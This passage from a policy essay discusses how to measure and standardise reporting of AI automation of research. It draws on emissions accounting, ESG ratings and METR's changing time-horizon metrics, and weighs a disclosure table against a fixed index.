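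A well-understood natural unit such as the tonne helps, but it doesn't make companies report completely. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) say in *The Signal in the Noise* that the data provider Trucost had estimated 80% of its scope 1 and 2 figures and about 95% of its scope 3 figures, largely because companies hadn't reported them.

ESG ratings are the closest match for AI acceleration figures in that neither has a natural unit. But hours of research work are easier to count than good conduct, so a common automation share is probably a more realistic aim than a common ESG rating.

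### A yardstick that lasted ten months

Methods for measuring emissions stay usable for years, but METR's "time horizon" has needed new tasks twice in 2026. It rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time they take a person.

When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating, because it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks (METR, 2026). In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. To put an upper limit on what a model can do, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them.

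METR published its next version on 20 November. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

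The new tasks cover the kind of judgement that A and B need for research direction. A measure limited to coding would have missed the 1,200 hours in which AI leads nothing. But METR improved its test by changing what it measures, so comparing models over time requires scores for old and new models on the same tasks. If a developer has withdrawn an old model, nobody outside the company can retest it.

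Changes in how people work can also make a method obsolete. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that running several agents at once complicates any measure based on the time a task takes. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. If a researcher supervises four tasks for an hour, a standard needs a rule for whether to count each task as an hour or fifteen minutes.

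METR has also tried a measure that doesn't depend on task length. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. METR estimated that people in a public contest to train a small language model faster spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The horizons of six AI models ranged from zero to $3,300. Dollars are a convenient common unit, but the result depends on an assumed wage of $150 an hour and a rough estimate of how long people had worked.

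### Secrecy, and reasons to publish a high or a low figure

A standard is easier to negotiate among only a handful of developers, but readers can learn more about each developer from its figure. Anthropic defended its redactions of METR's assessment partly on safety grounds. Naam calls it irresponsible for a company to withhold the most compelling evidence when it says it will soon double its pace, and wants developers to compete on openness.

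The example suggests that both positions are partly right. Competitors learn very little from A's 28%, but from the breakdown behind it they learn that AI can already lead 40% of experiments, which might persuade a slower company to let AI lead more of its own. Yet readers need that breakdown to follow the reconciliation. Chan and colleagues mention the option of sharing sensitive metrics with outside auditors, who could check the whole reconciliation. The public would see only the first and last figures and would have to take the steps between them on trust.

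Developers may also want their figures to come out high or low, depending on who is reading. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, and that investors study METR's chart closely. A low figure can also be useful. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that by the time AI lets Anthropic make two years of progress in one, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development. A figure below that threshold gives the company more time to take those steps.

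Anthropic faced both incentives in autumn 2026. According to Infobae, METR reviewed Anthropic's data while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. These incentives make an auditor's job harder even if nobody distorted a number. She usually knows which error to look for, such as overstated profits or understated emissions. But B could show 56% to investors and 28% to a regulator, so she would have to check both figures for errors in both directions.

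### Set a standard now, or wait?

One argument for a provisional standard is that developers are already settling which method to use through what they publish. Google's chart of success rates resembles OpenAI's, and OpenAI hopes its reports will advance "shared measurement norms" across the industry. If nobody else proposes a method, the first company to publish will have chosen one for everyone, and that company has an interest in the result.

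Evidence is also lost with delay, because programmers are already reluctant to do some tasks without AI, and developers will find it harder every year to estimate how long the work used to take. A can recalculate today's share under a better method later if it records its hours and keeps its work logs now, but it may have no base year to recalculate if it waits for a perfect definition.

The argument against a standard is that it could make everyone use a poor metric for years. Three of the researchers who documented the confusion in ESG ratings still oppose making the ratings uniform. In their 2023 article, Berg and colleagues write that this would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could manipulate, and would discourage anyone from looking for a better one. They estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a rating, but think investors can recover the useful part by combining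 several ratings. Chan and colleagues similarly expect different metrics of research automation to make up for one another's weaknesses.

A fixed index can also miss the change that matters most. Suppose AI begins to lead 10% of A's research direction, or 120 hours, while people take back 120 hours of coding. AI still leads 840 of 3,000 hours, so the published share stays at 28%. A regulator who watched only that share wouldn't notice that AI had started choosing what to study.

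The index may become useless before a slow committee can finish defining it. The GHG Protocol, for example, needs until late 2028 just to revise its Corporate Standard. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly approaches full automation by the end of that year. Six months of data are a weak basis for such a forecast, but if it is roughly right, a share of work at the "leads" level will soon have little room to rise.

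For ESG, the 2023 article recommends, as a compromise, that regulators standardise what companies disclose and let the ratings differ. It also recommends a common set of categories, so that readers can compare ratings part by part. For AI, this would mean requiring developers to disclose the table of tasks, hours and AI-led shares from which all four figures for A and B are calculated. Each developer could still publish its own index, and readers who preferred a different weighting could use the table to calculate their own.

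That seems better than either a compulsory index or no standard at all. Critics object to uniform ESG ratings partly because people value different things, and no formula can settle whether emissions matter more than discrimination. The choice between tasks and hours depends less on values, because only hours fit the formula for a speed-up. A standard could therefore specify hours for calculating speed-ups without claiming that an hour of coding is worth as much as an hour spent choosing a research question.

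Even a disclosure rule has to define a task and what counts as AI leading one, and those definitions will become outdated. The rule could expire after a year unless it is renewed. Whenever a definition changed, developers would report one period under both the old and new definitions.
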